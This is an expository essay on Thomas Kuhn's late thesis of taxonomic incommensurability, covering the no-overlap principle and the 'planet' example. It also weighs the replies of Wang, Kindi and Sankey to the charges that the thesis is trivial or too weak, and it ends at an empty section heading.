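# Is Kuhn's taxonomic incommensurability more than ordinary meaning change?

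## Kuhn's late thesis and the two charges against it

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) was an American historian and philosopher of science, best known for *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In that book he argued that science does not grow only by adding new facts to old ones. Sometimes a scientific community replaces one way of working with another, as astronomers did when they moved from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred system, and Kuhn held that the old way and the new are "incommensurable". He borrowed the word from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length goes a whole number of times into both. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend also applied the word to scientific theories in print in 1962.

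According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn came to the idea as a graduate student in the 1940s, while struggling with passages in Aristotle's physics that looked like nonsense. They began to make sense when he saw that Aristotle's word for "motion" covered growth, decay and other kinds of change as well as change of place, so a stone's fall and a plant's growth were both cases of it.

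In 1962 Kuhn used "incommensurable" to cover several differences between scientists on either side of a revolution. They disagreed about which problems mattered, saw different things when they looked from the same spot, and gave old words new meanings. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, traces how Kuhn later narrowed the term. Around 1970 Kuhn began to confine it to language, arguing that no common language exists into which both theories could be translated without loss. In a 1982 paper, *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), he argued that translation fails only locally. Most of the words that two theories share keep their meanings, and only small clusters of words that scientists define in terms of one another resist translation. From about 1987 he attributed the failure to a single class of words, kind terms, and to a rule about how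 such words fit together. McDonough (2003), in *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name*, calls this Kuhn's most mature diagnosis and remarks that most commentators had missed it. Kuhn said that the local version was what he had meant all along, but Sankey replies that readers of the 1962 book could hardly have known that.

### Words for kinds

Much of the argument depends on the distinction that the logician Gottlob Frege drew between sense and reference. The sense of a term is the concept or description that a speaker associates with it. Its reference is whatever in the world it picks out. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, since one describes a light before dawn and the other a light after dusk, but both refer to Venus. A change of theory may therefore change a word's sense without changing its reference, or it may change both. In *Incommensurability*, his opening remarks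 to a 1999 conference, Sankey credits Israel Scheffler with first using this point against Kuhn and Feyerabend, in 1967.

A kind term is a word for a class of things that speakers treat as belonging together and about which they form general expectations. In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) gave a rough grammatical test for English, where kind terms are mostly the words that take "a" or "an", either alone ("a dog", "a chair") or in a phrase ("a gold ring"). They cover natural kinds, manufactured things and social kinds. The expectations matter more than the grammar. Someone who learns that the animal next door is a dog expects it to bark and to need walking. "Things I bought on Tuesday" is not a kind term, because people who know that something belongs to that class expect nothing further of it.

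Kuhn called a community's structured stock of kind terms its lexicon. Speakers learn these terms in groups. Bojana Mladenović's *Editor's Introduction* (2022) to Kuhn's unfinished last book gives the example of a child who learns "swan" partly by learning that swans are not ducks and that both are fowl. Similarly, nobody masters "liquid" without "solid" and "gas". Members' individual lexicons need not be identical. One birdwatcher may identify swans by the neck and another by the call, but on Kuhn's account they must share the lexicon's structure, meaning which kinds there are and how those kinds relate to one another.

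Translation, in Kuhn's strict use, means replacing the words of one language with words or phrases of another that keep both sense and reference. McDowell (2025), in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, quotes two conditions from Kuhn's 1982 paper. The receiving language must already exist, and translating must not change its meanings. The translation must also consist only of replacements, though not necessarily word for word. For example, English has no single adjective for the French *frileux*, but replacing it with the phrase "who feels the cold easily" counts as translation.

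Kuhn considered "The cat sat on the mat", an example he took from the linguist John Lyons, harder to translate. A French speaker can find a true sentence about any particular mat, using *tapis* for one, *paillasson* for another and *carpette* for a third, but no single French sentence is true in exactly the same situations as the English one. Joining the three nouns with "or" would probably not have satisfied Kuhn because, as Sankey reports, he required a translation to preserve the categories of the original and the relations between them. A French speaker can still understand the English sentence by learning English. But she then has two lexicons and must remember which one is in use, so Kuhn said that the process produces bilinguals, not translators.

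### The no-overlap principle

Kuhn's rule for kind terms, which he sometimes called the no-overlap principle, is that two kinds may share members only if one contains the other. Dogs and animals can share members because every dog is an animal, but no dog is also a cat, and no gold ring is also a silver ring. The rule rests on the idea that each kind term carries its own expectations. If two kinds crossed, so that they shared some members while each also had members the other lacked, the shared members would fall under conflicting expectations.

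The platypus seemed to break the rule. It has fur, warm blood, webbed feet and a bill like a duck's, and it lays eggs but feeds its young on milk. Eighteenth-century European naturalists wondered whether it was a mammal, a bird, a reptile or a hoax. In Kuhn's view, a community in this position must redesign part of its classification rather than put the animal in two categories. Zoologists now class the platypus as a monotreme, an egg-laying mammal, so they no longer treat live birth as a feature of all mammals.

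Taxonomic incommensurability, Kuhn's late thesis, applies the same rule between communities. Some kind terms of one theory cannot be added to another theory's lexicon because they would cut across kinds already in it. Kuhn insisted that the differences that produce incommensurability are "not any old differences". He listed two sources besides violations of the no-overlap principle. One is a difference over which words count as kind terms, and the other is a restriction on hierarchies that he did not explain.

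The principle looks false as a claim about every scientific kind, and McDonough argues this with textbook examples. Mammals and carnivores overlap, though neither group contains the other, and biologists generalise about both. Most salts, but not all, are strong electrolytes, and some strong electrolytes are not salts. Kuhn himself had doubts about words such as "mass" and "force", which physicists learn together with laws and not by contrast with neighbouring kinds. The *Editor's Introduction* records that he was still struggling with them when he died. The obvious response is to restrict the principle to terms that compete to classify the same things, such as "solid", "liquid" and "gas". This weaker version is enough for Kuhn's favourite example.

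### Eight bodies in the sky

The example is the word "planet". In the second century, Ptolemy set the Earth at rest in the middle of the universe, and astronomers in his tradition counted the bodies that wander against the fixed stars as planets. In 1543, Copernicus put the Earth in motion around the Sun. The table gives the two classifications. The Copernican column shows the scheme as it later settled, since the word "satellite" and a firm belief that the Sun is a star both came after Copernicus.

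| Body | Ptolemaic astronomy | Copernican astronomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | planet | satellite |
| Mercury | planet | planet |
| Venus | planet | planet |
| Sun | planet | star |
| Earth | not a planet | planet |
| Mars | planet | planet |
| Jupiter | planet | planet |
| Saturn | planet | planet |

The Ptolemaic list of planets has seven bodies and the Copernican list has six, with five on both. Only the Ptolemaic list includes the Sun and the Moon, and only the Copernican list includes the Earth, so the two kinds overlap but neither contains the other.

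If "planet" has its Ptolemaic meaning, the Copernican sentence "planets travel around the Sun" has the Sun travelling around itself and leaves out the Earth. The Ptolemaic astronomer might add a second word, "planet-two", for the Copernican kind. But Mars would then be both a planet and a planet-two, and he would expect it to circle the Earth as a planet and the Sun as a planet-two. He can name the six Copernican bodies one by one, but if Kuhn is right, he cannot use the Copernican general word and its expectations while keeping his own. Kuhn concluded that "planets travel around the sun" and "planets travel around the earth" do not differ simply over a fact.

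### What ordinary meaning change is

Words often change their meanings without any such trouble. In ordinary meaning change, a word gains, loses or shifts members, or speakers come to believe new things about its members, while related words keep their meanings. After William Herschel found Uranus in 1781, "planet" soon gained a seventh member, and nobody had to redraw the line between planets, stars and satellites. When Europeans learned that some swans are black, they dropped the belief that all swans are white, and "duck" and "goose" kept their meanings.

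Sankey pointed out that Kuhn, around 1970, sometimes inferred incommensurability from change of meaning alone, and that this inference is invalid. If speakers agreed to call cats "dogs" and dogs "cats", both words would have new meanings, but anyone who knew of the switch could translate every sentence. Where a new meaning has no single matching word in the other vocabulary, a phrase will often serve. So a change of meaning is not enough to make translation fail, and in his last years Kuhn offered crossing kinds as the main part of what else is needed.

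### Two charges

Critics make two different charges against this thesis. One, the triviality charge, is that it holds of every conceptual revision, so the apparatus of lexicons and overlap adds nothing to the familiar remark that concepts change. The critic expects any serious revision of a concept to produce a version that crosses some older one, in which case "incommensurable" is only a grand word for "revised". Kuhn's own work gives the charge some support. His simplest example concerns floor coverings, and the *Editor's Introduction* presents his late view as finding incommensurability across languages, cultures and social groups, with scientific communities as a special case. To answer the charge, a defender needs examples of real conceptual revision in which no kinds cross. The discovery of Uranus seems to involve no crossing, but a critic may fairly reply that finding one more planet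 hardly revises the concept of a planet.

The weakness charge is that Kuhn's late thesis, even if true, does not prevent theories from being compared. A critic can accept that "planet" resists translation and still make this charge. In a 2018 paper that McDowell quotes, Sankey argues that the terms of rival theories about the same things will either refer to the same objects or overlap in what they refer to, so the claims of one theory can still agree or disagree with those of the other. For example, both astronomers can point at Mars, predict where it will stand among the stars next month, and check the prediction by looking.

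Kuhn conceded a good deal on this point. He complained in 1976 that readers had taken "incommensurable" to mean "incomparable", pointing out that one can compare the side of a square with its diagonal as precisely as one likes. By 1990 he was saying that incommensurability was far from the threat to rational evaluation that people had taken it for. But in late writings that McDowell quotes, he held that nobody can compare two beliefs directly with the observational evidence if no single language can state both, and that the usual picture of choosing between them on that evidence "cannot be quite right". To sustain the weakness charge, a critic has to defeat this remaining claim.

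Settling one charge would not settle the other. If historians found crossing kinds in only a handful of episodes, including the Copernican one, the triviality charge would fail, but astronomers on both sides could still have checked their predictions for Mars. If crossing kinds instead turned up in every revision of every concept and did block comparison, the triviality charge would be correct, and Kuhn's thesis would be more alarming than he intended.

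A defence against one charge can also make the other harder to answer. Kuhn's best defence against the charge of triviality is to say that the thesis concerns only a few words, in the places where two lexicons differ in structure. But the fewer the words, the more vocabulary the rival theories share, and Kuhn had already accepted in 1982 that the shared terms are enough for scientists to discuss their differences and choose between theories.

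## The case that taxonomic change is a distinct kind of change

To answer the triviality charge, a defender needs two discoveries of comparable weight, one that left a lexicon intact and one that did not. Kuhn discussed two words that suit this purpose, "gold" and "water", in *Dubbing and Redubbing* (1990).

### What a lexicon can absorb

Chemists have learned a lot about gold, most importantly that it is the element with atomic number 79, meaning that each of its atoms has 79 protons. They can now identify it by X-ray spectroscopy as well as by its colour and softness. But apart from some forgeries and impure samples that better instruments have exposed, the word "gold" still refers to the same stuff it always has. Kuhn thought the word was about as neutral between theories as a word can be.

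"Water" has a different history. Around 1750 chemists still sorted substances roughly by whether they were solid, liquid or gaseous. They took water to be an element and liquidity to be part of its nature, and some of them used the word for liquids in general. In the 1780s, during what historians long called the Chemical Revolution, chemists rearranged this classification so that one substance could exist in all three states. The difference between ice and water became a matter for physics and no longer separated two chemical kinds. Kuhn argued that chemists could not have discovered that water is a compound of two gases, hydrogen and oxygen, without the rest of this rearrangement.

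Suppose a chemist in 1750 had tried to add a new kind, "everything made of H2O", to the kinds he already had. It would cross his kind "solid", because both would include ice, but only the new kind would include liquid water and only "solid" would include iron. Adding "having atomic number 79" would cause no new overlap, because it has the same members as "gold". The old scheme already had some overlap, since goldsmiths still called gold "gold" after melting it. Still, the contrast is a problem for the view that all conceptual revision is alike. Learning that atomic number 79 makes something gold was a much bigger change in belief than learning of one more planet, yet the word "gold" kept the same members.

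Kuhn gave the general argument in his 1990 address. People need a lexicon before they can describe anything. With it they can make many statements, and they use ordinary evidence to decide which to accept. Most discoveries either settle a choice between statements people could already make or add a word that fits beside the existing ones. A few, like the platypus, break the no-overlap principle, so people have to redesign part of the lexicon before they can state what they have found.

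Kuhn's taxonomic account changed what he meant by a revolution. In 1962 he had divided scientific developments into those that simply add to knowledge and those that require people to give up something they believed. In his unfinished book he planned to divide them by whether they need a local change of taxonomy. People often give up beliefs, as Europeans did when they first saw black swans, but on the later definition that was not even a small revolution.

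How much of a lexicon must change depends on what a taxonomy is. Ian Hacking took up Kuhn's idea of a taxonomy in *Working in a New World*, a 1993 essay on lectures that Kuhn had not published. In *Taxonomy, truth-value gaps and incommensurability*, Wang (2002) refers readers to Hacking for the detail and briefly defines a taxonomy as the structure that gives a community its shared kinds and the shared relations of likeness and unlikeness between them.

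Given the no-overlap principle, the kinds form a tree whose branches can divide repeatedly but never rejoin. This gives Kuhn a test that loose talk of changed meanings lacks, which is whether the kinds of both communities still form a tree when combined. They do when Uranus is added to the planets, but not when the Ptolemaic and Copernican planets are combined, because Mars would then be on two branches, neither of which grows out of the other. The test has the same exceptions as the principle, such as mammals and carnivores.

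In "Afterwords", a 1993 reply to critics that Wang quotes at length, Kuhn also explained why people do not tolerate the crossing. Aristotle's followers and Newton's can each use their own word for motion safely as long as they talk among themselves. When they talk to each other, a falling stone brings both sets of expectations into play. Speakers cannot limit those expectations to the shared cases, because people use kind terms to apply what they have learned to new cases. Kuhn held that such a situation never lasts, and that either one word drives out the other or the community splits in two.

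Kuhn compared the formation of a new scientific specialty to the formation of a new biological species. Physical chemistry and molecular biology each began where two older sciences seemed to overlap, and people hailed them as reunifications. Instead, each became another specialty with its own journals, societies and vocabulary. Kuhn thought the barrier to communication between specialties might do some good, as the barrier to interbreeding does for species, by letting each group develop more precise tools for a narrower range of problems.

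The comparison with speciation makes it harder to draw a clean line between enlarging a lexicon and rebuilding it. Biologists can seldom tell that a species is forming until well afterwards, and they cannot date the event. The *Editor's Introduction* reports that Kuhn came to hold a similar view of science. He thought that scientists who live through a revolution share most of their words and beliefs, can follow their opponents' arguments throughout, and change their minds in small steps for reasons both sides recognise. Only the historian, looking back over a long period, sees two lexicons that do not fit. So a rebuilt lexicon differs from an enlarged one in its final structure, but the people rebuilding it may not notice any difference as they go.

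### Words that people learn together with laws

A second argument explains why a change in one word also affects related words. The main example in *Dubbing and Redubbing* is the use of "force", "mass" and "weight" in Newtonian mechanics.

Students start mechanics already knowing words for bodies, places, times and speeds. They learn "force" from examples and hardly at all from definitions. The teacher shows them a stretched spring and a muscular push, and tells them, against their intuition, that a body under no force moves in a straight line at constant speed. Children, like Aristotle's followers, think that a thrown ball moves under force and a falling stone does not, whereas a Newtonian says that both do. Kuhn recalled that a lecture demonstration of a block of ice sliding on a sheet of glass helped him give up the older idea.

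The students must then learn to measure force, usually with a spring balance. To read one properly, they have to accept Newton's third law, that the spring pulls on the weight exactly as hard as the weight pulls on the spring, and Hooke's law, that the pull is proportional to the stretch. They learn the word "force" together with these two laws of nature, and the linguistic part of the lesson can't be separated from the factual part.

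Kuhn described two ways to learn the word "mass." In one, the teacher presents Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, as the way things are, and students use it to measure mass. They can then discover by observation that bodies attract one another in proportion to the product of their masses. In the other, the teacher starts from gravity, and students measure mass by gravitational attraction and later discover the second law by experiment. People who learned the word in different ways communicate easily, apply it to the same things and agree on every law. They differ only in which law they learned with the word and which they discovered, and this never comes up in ordinary work.

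How a physicist learned the word "mass" matters when Newton's theory fails. Kuhn imagined astronomers finding that the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the Earth, does not move as the theory predicts. Those who learned "mass" from the second law would feel free to alter the law of gravity, but an altered second law would sound to them like a misuse of words. Those who learned it from the law of gravity would feel the reverse. If neither repair worked, they would have to alter both laws at once. Neither law would then fix the meanings of the old words, and "force", "mass" and "weight" would all shift together. In Kuhn's view, this is what happened with Einstein. Physicists can write down equations that look like revised versions of Newton's, but some of the symbols in them now attach to different features of nature.

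On Kuhn's account, revising a single law does not change the lexicon. Students learn each word through many examples, and if one turns out to be wrong, the others keep the word's meaning stable. This helps answer the triviality charge, which would be unanswerable if every new belief altered every meaning. But Kuhn did not say how many laws can be given up before the lexicon changes. He asked whether Newtonian mechanics could survive losing one of four central laws, or two, or three, and compared these questions with Wittgenstein's "Could one play chess without the queen?" He said they have no yes or no answers. This makes the difference between revising laws and changing the lexicon a matter of degree, whereas the tree test made it sharp.

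Wang tries to bring the two together by arguing that the no-overlap principle applies most strictly to words such as "mass". "Dogs bark" is a rule of thumb, so a dog that never barks doesn't refute it. But the expectations attached to "mass" are laws without exceptions, so if one lump of matter falls under both Newton's word and Einstein's, the two sets of laws contradict each other about that lump. This helps explain why nobody uses both words for the same job. However, it makes the conflict one between laws, and a critic may say that the laws already conflicted before anyone mentioned kinds.

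### Sentences that drop out of play

Aristotle held that there is no void, meaning no place empty of body. According to the *Editor's Introduction*, Kuhn's favourite use of this example was to show why modern readers are too quick to call the sentence false. Aristotle understood a thing's place as the inner boundary of whatever surrounds it, so a place with nothing in it was a contradiction in terms, and "there is no void" was trivially true in his lexicon. A modern physicist who says the same words is making a claim about pumps and interstellar space, and evidence from pumps has no bearing on what Aristotle said.

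Kuhn generalised this by dividing the assessment of a statement into two parts. We first ask whether the statement is a candidate for truth or falsity at all, which depends on the lexicon. If it is, we ask whether the evidence supports asserting it, which the normal rules of evidence settle. Kuhn credited Hacking, who had suggested in 1982 that new styles of reasoning bring new candidates for truth and falsity into science.

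For Kuhn, to treat a sentence as a candidate for truth or falsity is to accept it as a move in a game whose main rule is that nobody may assert both a statement and its contrary. Poets and mystics may ignore the rule, but someone who ignores it in a scientific argument is no longer taking part in the argument. Kuhn believed that every human community plays this game, and that communities with different lexicons play it with partly different sentences. He concluded that Aristotle was making a move in the game when he wrote that there is no void, but that a historian who repeats the sentence to modern readers is not, because she is speaking one community's language to members of another.

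Someone who changes her mind may come to think that a sentence she took to be true is false. If Kuhn is right, a change of lexicon leaves some sentences neither true nor false. This is the clearest sense in which a change of taxonomy could be a separate kind of change. According to the *Editor's Introduction*, Kuhn accepted relativism about what people can say but rejected relativism about truth.

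Kuhn also allowed for a milder case. A sentence may be a candidate for truth or falsity in both lexicons but make a different statement in each, so that strong evidence for one statement is no evidence for the other. "Planets travel around the Earth" looks like an example. A Copernican who knows which seven bodies Ptolemy meant can check them one at a time and will find that only the Moon travels around the Earth. He has good reason to call the sentence false, which suggests it is still a candidate. Kuhn's best-known illustration therefore supports the weaker claim, that the sentence now makes a different statement, better than the stronger claim that it no longer makes one.

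### Wang's repair

Kuhn never finished this line of thought, and until the end he mixed it with another, which equates incommensurability with the failure of translation. Wang sets out the argument from translation in four steps:

1. People who speak two rival scientific languages can communicate effectively only if translation between the languages is possible.
2. Translation is possible only if the kind terms of the two languages match up systematically, so that each has a partner with the same members.
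3. The kind terms match up in this way only if the two languages share a taxonomy.
4. So people can communicate effectively across two scientific languages only if the languages share a taxonomy.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Wang thinks the argument's weak point is its reliance on translation. He argues that translation is neither necessary nor sufficient for communication. Kuhn's own bilinguals make it plausible that translation is unnecessary, since they understand both sides without translating either. Wang adds that untranslatability explains nothing by itself. Saying that two theories are incommensurable because no one can translate between them only restates the puzzle. Without translation, Kuhn's argument has nothing to connect different taxonomies to the communication breakdowns they are supposed to cause.

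Wang fills the gap with truth-value candidates, drawing on Kuhn's scattered remarks about possible worlds. A possible world is a way things might have been that speakers can describe with their lexicon. Ordinary science tries to discover which of these worlds is the actual one. A sentence has a truth value in a language only if the situation it describes is possible there. The sentence is true if that situation is also actual and false if it is not. If the lexicon cannot describe the situation, the sentence is neither true nor false, which Wang calls a truth-value gap. On his definition, two scientific languages are incommensurable when core sentences of one have truth values in that language but lack them in the other, because the two taxonomies do not match.

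The link to communication comes from the law of non-contradiction, the rule that a sentence and its negation are never both true. Under this law, "P and not P" is always false. But if P is neither true nor false, then "not P" is neither, and so is "P and not P". The law therefore doesn't constrain arguments about P. Two people can argue about whether P is true only if both accept that it is a candidate for being true or false.

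Wang's main scientific example is simultaneity. Newton pictured time as a single line on which every event has its place, regardless of what else exists. In his physics, "event 1 and event 2 happen at the same time" is true or false for any two events. In Einstein's theory of relativity the time between two events depends on the observer's motion. Say that one observer measures a time Δt and a distance d between them. A second observer, moving at speed v in the direction from the first event towards the second, measures the time as

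Δt′ = (Δt − vd/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. Let the events be one second and 600,000 kilometres apart, which is about twice the distance light covers in a second. An observer moving at half the speed of light then gets zero and finds them simultaneous. An observer at 80 per cent of the speed of light gets minus one second, so for her the second event comes first. No observer has a better claim than the others to be right. Wang gives the general condition, which is that the order depends on the observer whenever d is greater than c times Δt, so that light could not get from one event to the other in time.

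A relativistic physicist cannot answer yes or no when asked whether two such events are simultaneous, unless the question mentions an observer. According to Wang, the question without an observer presupposes a single order of time for the whole universe, and there is no such order in relativity. He concludes that the Newtonian sentence has no truth value in her language.

This is a better example than most, because the physicist's refusal to answer follows from her equations and not from a philosopher's opinion about meaning. But it applies only to events so far apart in space and so close together in time that light could not have passed from one to the other. For other events, all observers agree on which came first, and she will call "event 1 precedes event 2" true or false as readily as Newton would. Even where observers disagree, she can give the sentence a truth value by naming an observer,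 although it then no longer makes Newton's claim about absolute time. Wang himself distinguishes sentences that lack a truth value because something in them is unspecified from sentences that lack one because a presupposition has failed, and he holds only failed presuppositions responsible for breakdowns in communication. Simultaneity seems to involve both an unspecified observer and a failed presupposition of absolute time.

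It is also hard to see what simultaneity has to do with taxonomy. "Simultaneous" names a relation between events, not a kind, and no two kinds cross in the example. The same doubt applies to Wang's other extended case, a Chinese physician who says that an excess of yin in the spleen causes it to be painful. Wang thinks a Western doctor would wonder what the point of saying this was, rather than call it false. But the two medical vocabularies barely overlap at the level of theory, so adding "yin" to hers would not force any two of her kinds to cross. Wang recognises this, and counts wholly separate taxonomies as a second sort of mismatch beside crossing kinds. As a result, the no-overlap principle, which was meant to explain incommensurability, no longer covers all of it. The examples share a failed presupposition, and an unshared taxonomy is one variety of that failure.

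A sceptic may also deny that there are truth-value gaps. Bertrand Russell counted the sentence "The present king of France is bald" as false, because it implies that there is such a king. P. F. Strawson held that the question of its truth does not arise. A Western doctor who sides with Russell can say that there is no yin and that the physician's statement is therefore false. Wang acknowledges that philosophers have long disagreed about such gaps, and his reconstruction works only if Strawson is right.

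Wang's version has one large advantage over Kuhn's because it excludes the example that made Kuhn's thesis look most trivial, the floor coverings. Some translation always fails where there is a truth-value gap, but translation can also fail without one. French speakers can say whether any particular cat sat on any particular mat, so by Wang's standard the floor coverings are not a case of incommensurability.

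### Explaining what one cannot translate

Kuhn explained Aristotle and Ptolemy to English-speaking readers in English, and they understood him. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Donald Davidson thought this refuted him. Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, quotes both. Putnam wrote in 1981 that it is "totally incoherent" to call Galileo's notions incommensurable and then describe them at length. Davidson remarked that Kuhn was brilliant at saying what things were like before a revolution, and that he did it in "our post-revolutionary idiom". The argument is that if our language could not express a concept, nobody could explain that concept to us in it, so Kuhn's explanations show that our language can express the concepts he explains.

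Kuhn's first response, in the postscript to the second edition of *Structure*, gave up most of this position. He wrote that scientists who find themselves talking past one another can become translators. He had in mind the "radical translator" of the philosopher W. V. Quine, an imaginary linguist who has to make sense of an unknown language from its speakers' behaviour alone. Kuhn later decided that Quine had misdescribed this linguist. If she succeeds, she has learned the language, but she may still be unable to translate it into English.

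Kuhn's mature reply distinguished two claims that he thought people often confuse. He accepted that a speaker of any language can, with enough imagination and effort, come to understand whatever people say in another, but he denied that whatever people say in one language can also be said in any other. A historian who explains Aristotle in English is teaching a language. She describes cases, gives examples and warns against false friends until her readers can use Aristotle's word themselves. They then understand what he meant, even though English may still have no equivalent expression.

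She may even use the old word in English sentences, as long as she keeps it apart from the rest of the vocabulary. Kuhn compared it to "grue", a word philosophers invented for a puzzle about induction. An emerald is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and finds it green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Anyone can learn the definition, and philosophers discuss the word in English, but nobody uses it to predict the colour of the next emerald. In the same way, a historian's readers can learn which bodies Ptolemy called planets without using the word to form expectations about the sky.

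The reply succeeds against the charge of incoherence. The critics' argument depends on the premise that nobody can use a language to explain what that language cannot express, but people do this constantly when they teach. Adults, for example, teach children words that no combination of the children's existing words could replace.

Kuhn let a phrase translate *frileux*, so he must explain why his English gloss of Aristotle's word for motion, as covering all changes that have two end points, is not also a translation. He similarly allowed that modern chemists can pick out what people called water in 1750 by speaking of H2O particles packed closely together and moving rapidly. His answer has to be that such phrases pick out the members of the old kind but do not capture the kind itself. English speakers have no general expectations about changes with two end points, whereas Aristotle's followers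 had many and built a physics on them. The bilingual reply therefore depends on the claim that a translator must preserve the expectations attached to a kind term, which Davidson or Putnam could reject.

Kindi thinks that both sides started from a bad picture of translation, in which a concept has a fixed core that the translator carries over and gives a new word. If incommensurability means that there is no common core, then on this picture translation is impossible, and the critics are right that Kuhn's fluent explanations are a problem for him. Kindi argues that Kuhn, who took much from Wittgenstein, instead saw a concept as a long series of uses of a word, each of which extends the concept a little. A translator extends it further with foreign words, and she may have to adapt her own language to do so, as Cicero did when he coined Latin words to translate Greek.

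Kindi accepts that the old and new networks of words do not fit each other, but denies that this is an obstacle in principle to translation. She borrows a comparison from Wittgenstein, who likened the task to replacing a joke in one language with a joke in another. Such a problem can be solved, although there is no systematic method for solving it.

Much of Kindi's disagreement with Kuhn is over what to call translation. Kuhn used the word only for replacement strict enough that a manual could govern it. He never denied that skilled people produce responsible versions of old texts, and said that doing so takes "the greatest tact and taste". Kindi calls that skilled work translation, and considers it the only kind there is. On her usage, Davidson and Putnam have even less to object to, because a historian who explains Aristotle in English is translating him, and her success is not paradoxical.

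Kindi's solution helps Kuhn against Davidson but makes it harder to show that taxonomic change is distinct. Kuhn had said that scientific and literary texts raise much the same difficulties for the translator, and Kindi agrees. But poems and jokes are hard to translate even when no taxonomy has changed. If the only sign of incommensurability is that the translator has to use judgement, then it occurs in literature as well as science. A defender of Kuhn who accepts Kindi's solution must therefore stop using the difficulty of translation as evidence of incommensurability, and rely on crossing kinds and truth-value gaps to show how translating "planet" differs from translating a pun.

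## Sankey: translation fails, comparison survives

Howard Sankey, a philosopher of science at the University of Melbourne, agrees with Kuhn that some words of one theory have no translation in the vocabulary of another. In a 1997 survey of the debate, he broke the traditional incommensurability thesis into three parts: that the words of two theories differ in meaning, that translation between the theories therefore fails, and that nobody can therefore compare the theories' claims about the world. He accepts the first two and rejects the third.

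In *Taxonomic incommensurability* (1998), Sankey also says that Kuhn's late thesis fits "unproblematically" into a scientific realist framework. Realists hold that the world is independent of what anyone believes, that science aims at the truth about it, including its unobservable parts, and that theories get closer to that truth as science progresses. Kuhn rejected this picture and thought incommensurability gave him grounds to do so.

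Sankey makes the weakness charge in *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis* by offering a choice between two definitions. On the first, theories are incommensurable only when nobody can compare their content, and he expects history to contain very few such cases or none. On the second, theories are incommensurable whenever their special vocabularies resist exact translation. There may well be cases of this kind, but they are "of little or no interest", because the scientists involved can still understand both theories, choose between them rationally and keep learning about the things both describe.

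His case rests on the claim that the words of rival theories usually refer to at least some of the same things. To defend that claim, he needs an account of how words get their reference.

### How a word gets its reference

On one old account, a word refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it. If Ptolemy's "Mars" meant "the fifth of the planets that circle the Earth", it would refer to nothing, because no planets circle the Earth. On this account, almost any change of theory risks changing what words refer to. Sankey (2009), in *Scientific realism and the semantic incommensurability thesis*, finds that Kuhn and Feyerabend routinely inferred a change in reference from a change in description.

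The philosopher Saul Kripke proposed a different account, the causal theory of reference. Someone names a thing, typically by pointing at it, and later speakers pick up the name from earlier ones in a chain that leads back to the naming. Their beliefs about the thing don't affect what the name refers to. Ptolemy and Copernicus therefore both referred to Mars, although at least one of them was badly wrong about it.

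If the causal theory were right as it stands, no change of belief would ever change a word's reference, and critics of Kuhn would need no further argument. Sankey thinks they do need one, for three reasons.

The first comes from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who imagined a visitor to Mars naming a catlike animal a "schmat". The animal is a physical object, a living thing, a member of a species, a male or a female, and young or old, so pointing at it does not settle which of these kinds "schmat" names. The visitor has to add some description, such as that "schmat" names a species.

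Scientists can't point at things they can't observe, so they would have to name them by their effects, as whatever causes this or that. But nearly everything has some cause, so almost no such name could fail to refer. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. If "phlogiston" meant "whatever causes fire", it would refer to oxygen. Sankey considers this result plainly mistaken, since nothing behaves as phlogiston was supposed to.

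Finally, words sometimes change their reference, which would be impossible if the first naming fixed it permanently. Arthur Fine's example is "electron", which physicists first used for the unit of electric charge and later for a particle. Sankey also accepts Kuhn's example of "planet".

He therefore gives description back some role in fixing reference. When people name an observable kind, they perceive a sample and add a general word for the sort of kind they mean, such as "species" or "liquid". When they name something unobservable, they describe how it supposedly produces the effects they can see. "Phlogiston" then refers to nothing, because nothing fits the description.

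To allow for changes in reference, Sankey borrows an idea from Michael Devitt, who held that speakers attach a word to the world again each time they apply it to something in front of them. If they gradually start applying it to another kind of thing, its reference shifts to that kind. By this account, "planet" changed its reference after Copernicus, while "Mars" did not.

If descriptions help determine what a word refers to, its reference may not stay fixed. Sankey answers that reference changes word by word and much less often than beliefs do. Speakers mostly use a word to refer to whatever earlier speakers referred to by it. The description that helps fix reference to an observable kind contains so little that people can change nearly all their beliefs about the kind without changing the description. Even when a word refers to something unobservable, scientists can keep its reference while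 revising everything except their account of how the thing produces its effects.

### When one theory forbids another's word

Sankey assumes that a translation must preserve both a word's reference and the way the word gets that reference. He explains why translation fails by describing two ways in which this can be impossible.

In the first type, the basic laws of one theory rule out the description that fixes a word's reference in the other. Feyerabend's example of impetus, which Sankey recounts, seems to be a case of this. Medieval physicists thought that a thrower gives a stone an inner force, impetus, that keeps it moving. In Newton's physics a body needs no force to keep moving at a constant speed, so a Newtonian can't use "the force that keeps it moving" to pick anything out. Feyerabend added that she can't even say that impetus always accompanies momentum, because that too conflicts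 with her theory.

In the second, a word's reference is fixed in several ways that pick out the same things according to one theory but different things according to the other. "Planet" is an example. A Ptolemaic astronomer could pick out the planets by pointing at the lights that wander among the stars, or by describing them as the bodies that each circle the Earth on their own path, and he expected both methods to pick out the same seven. For a Copernican, pointing still picks out seven bodies, but the description fits only the Moon.

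Sankey connects this with the no-overlap principle. An astronomer who added the Ptolemaic kind to the Copernican lexicon would be treating bodies that obey different laws as one kind. Sankey therefore reaches Kuhn's result about "planet" without relying on a general ban on overlapping kinds. The kinds mammal and carnivore can overlap because picking out both is consistent with the laws of biology.

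Sankey also explains when a revision does not cause translation to fail. For example, "gold" remains translatable because a chemist today can still point at a ring and call it a sample of a metal, as a goldsmith could in 1700. His view therefore gives little support to the triviality charge, because it allows a community to change its beliefs a great deal without any word becoming untranslatable.

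Sankey's starting assumption, that a translation must preserve the way speakers identify what a term refers to, is open to question. Kuhn's two birdwatchers share the word "swan" although they recognise swans in different ways. Sankey would probably answer that each birdwatcher could use the other's method, whereas a Newtonian's theory rules out the description of impetus altogether. If a translation only has to preserve reference, there are fewer failures than Sankey finds, but that would hardly help Kuhn.

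### Which theory is closer to the truth?

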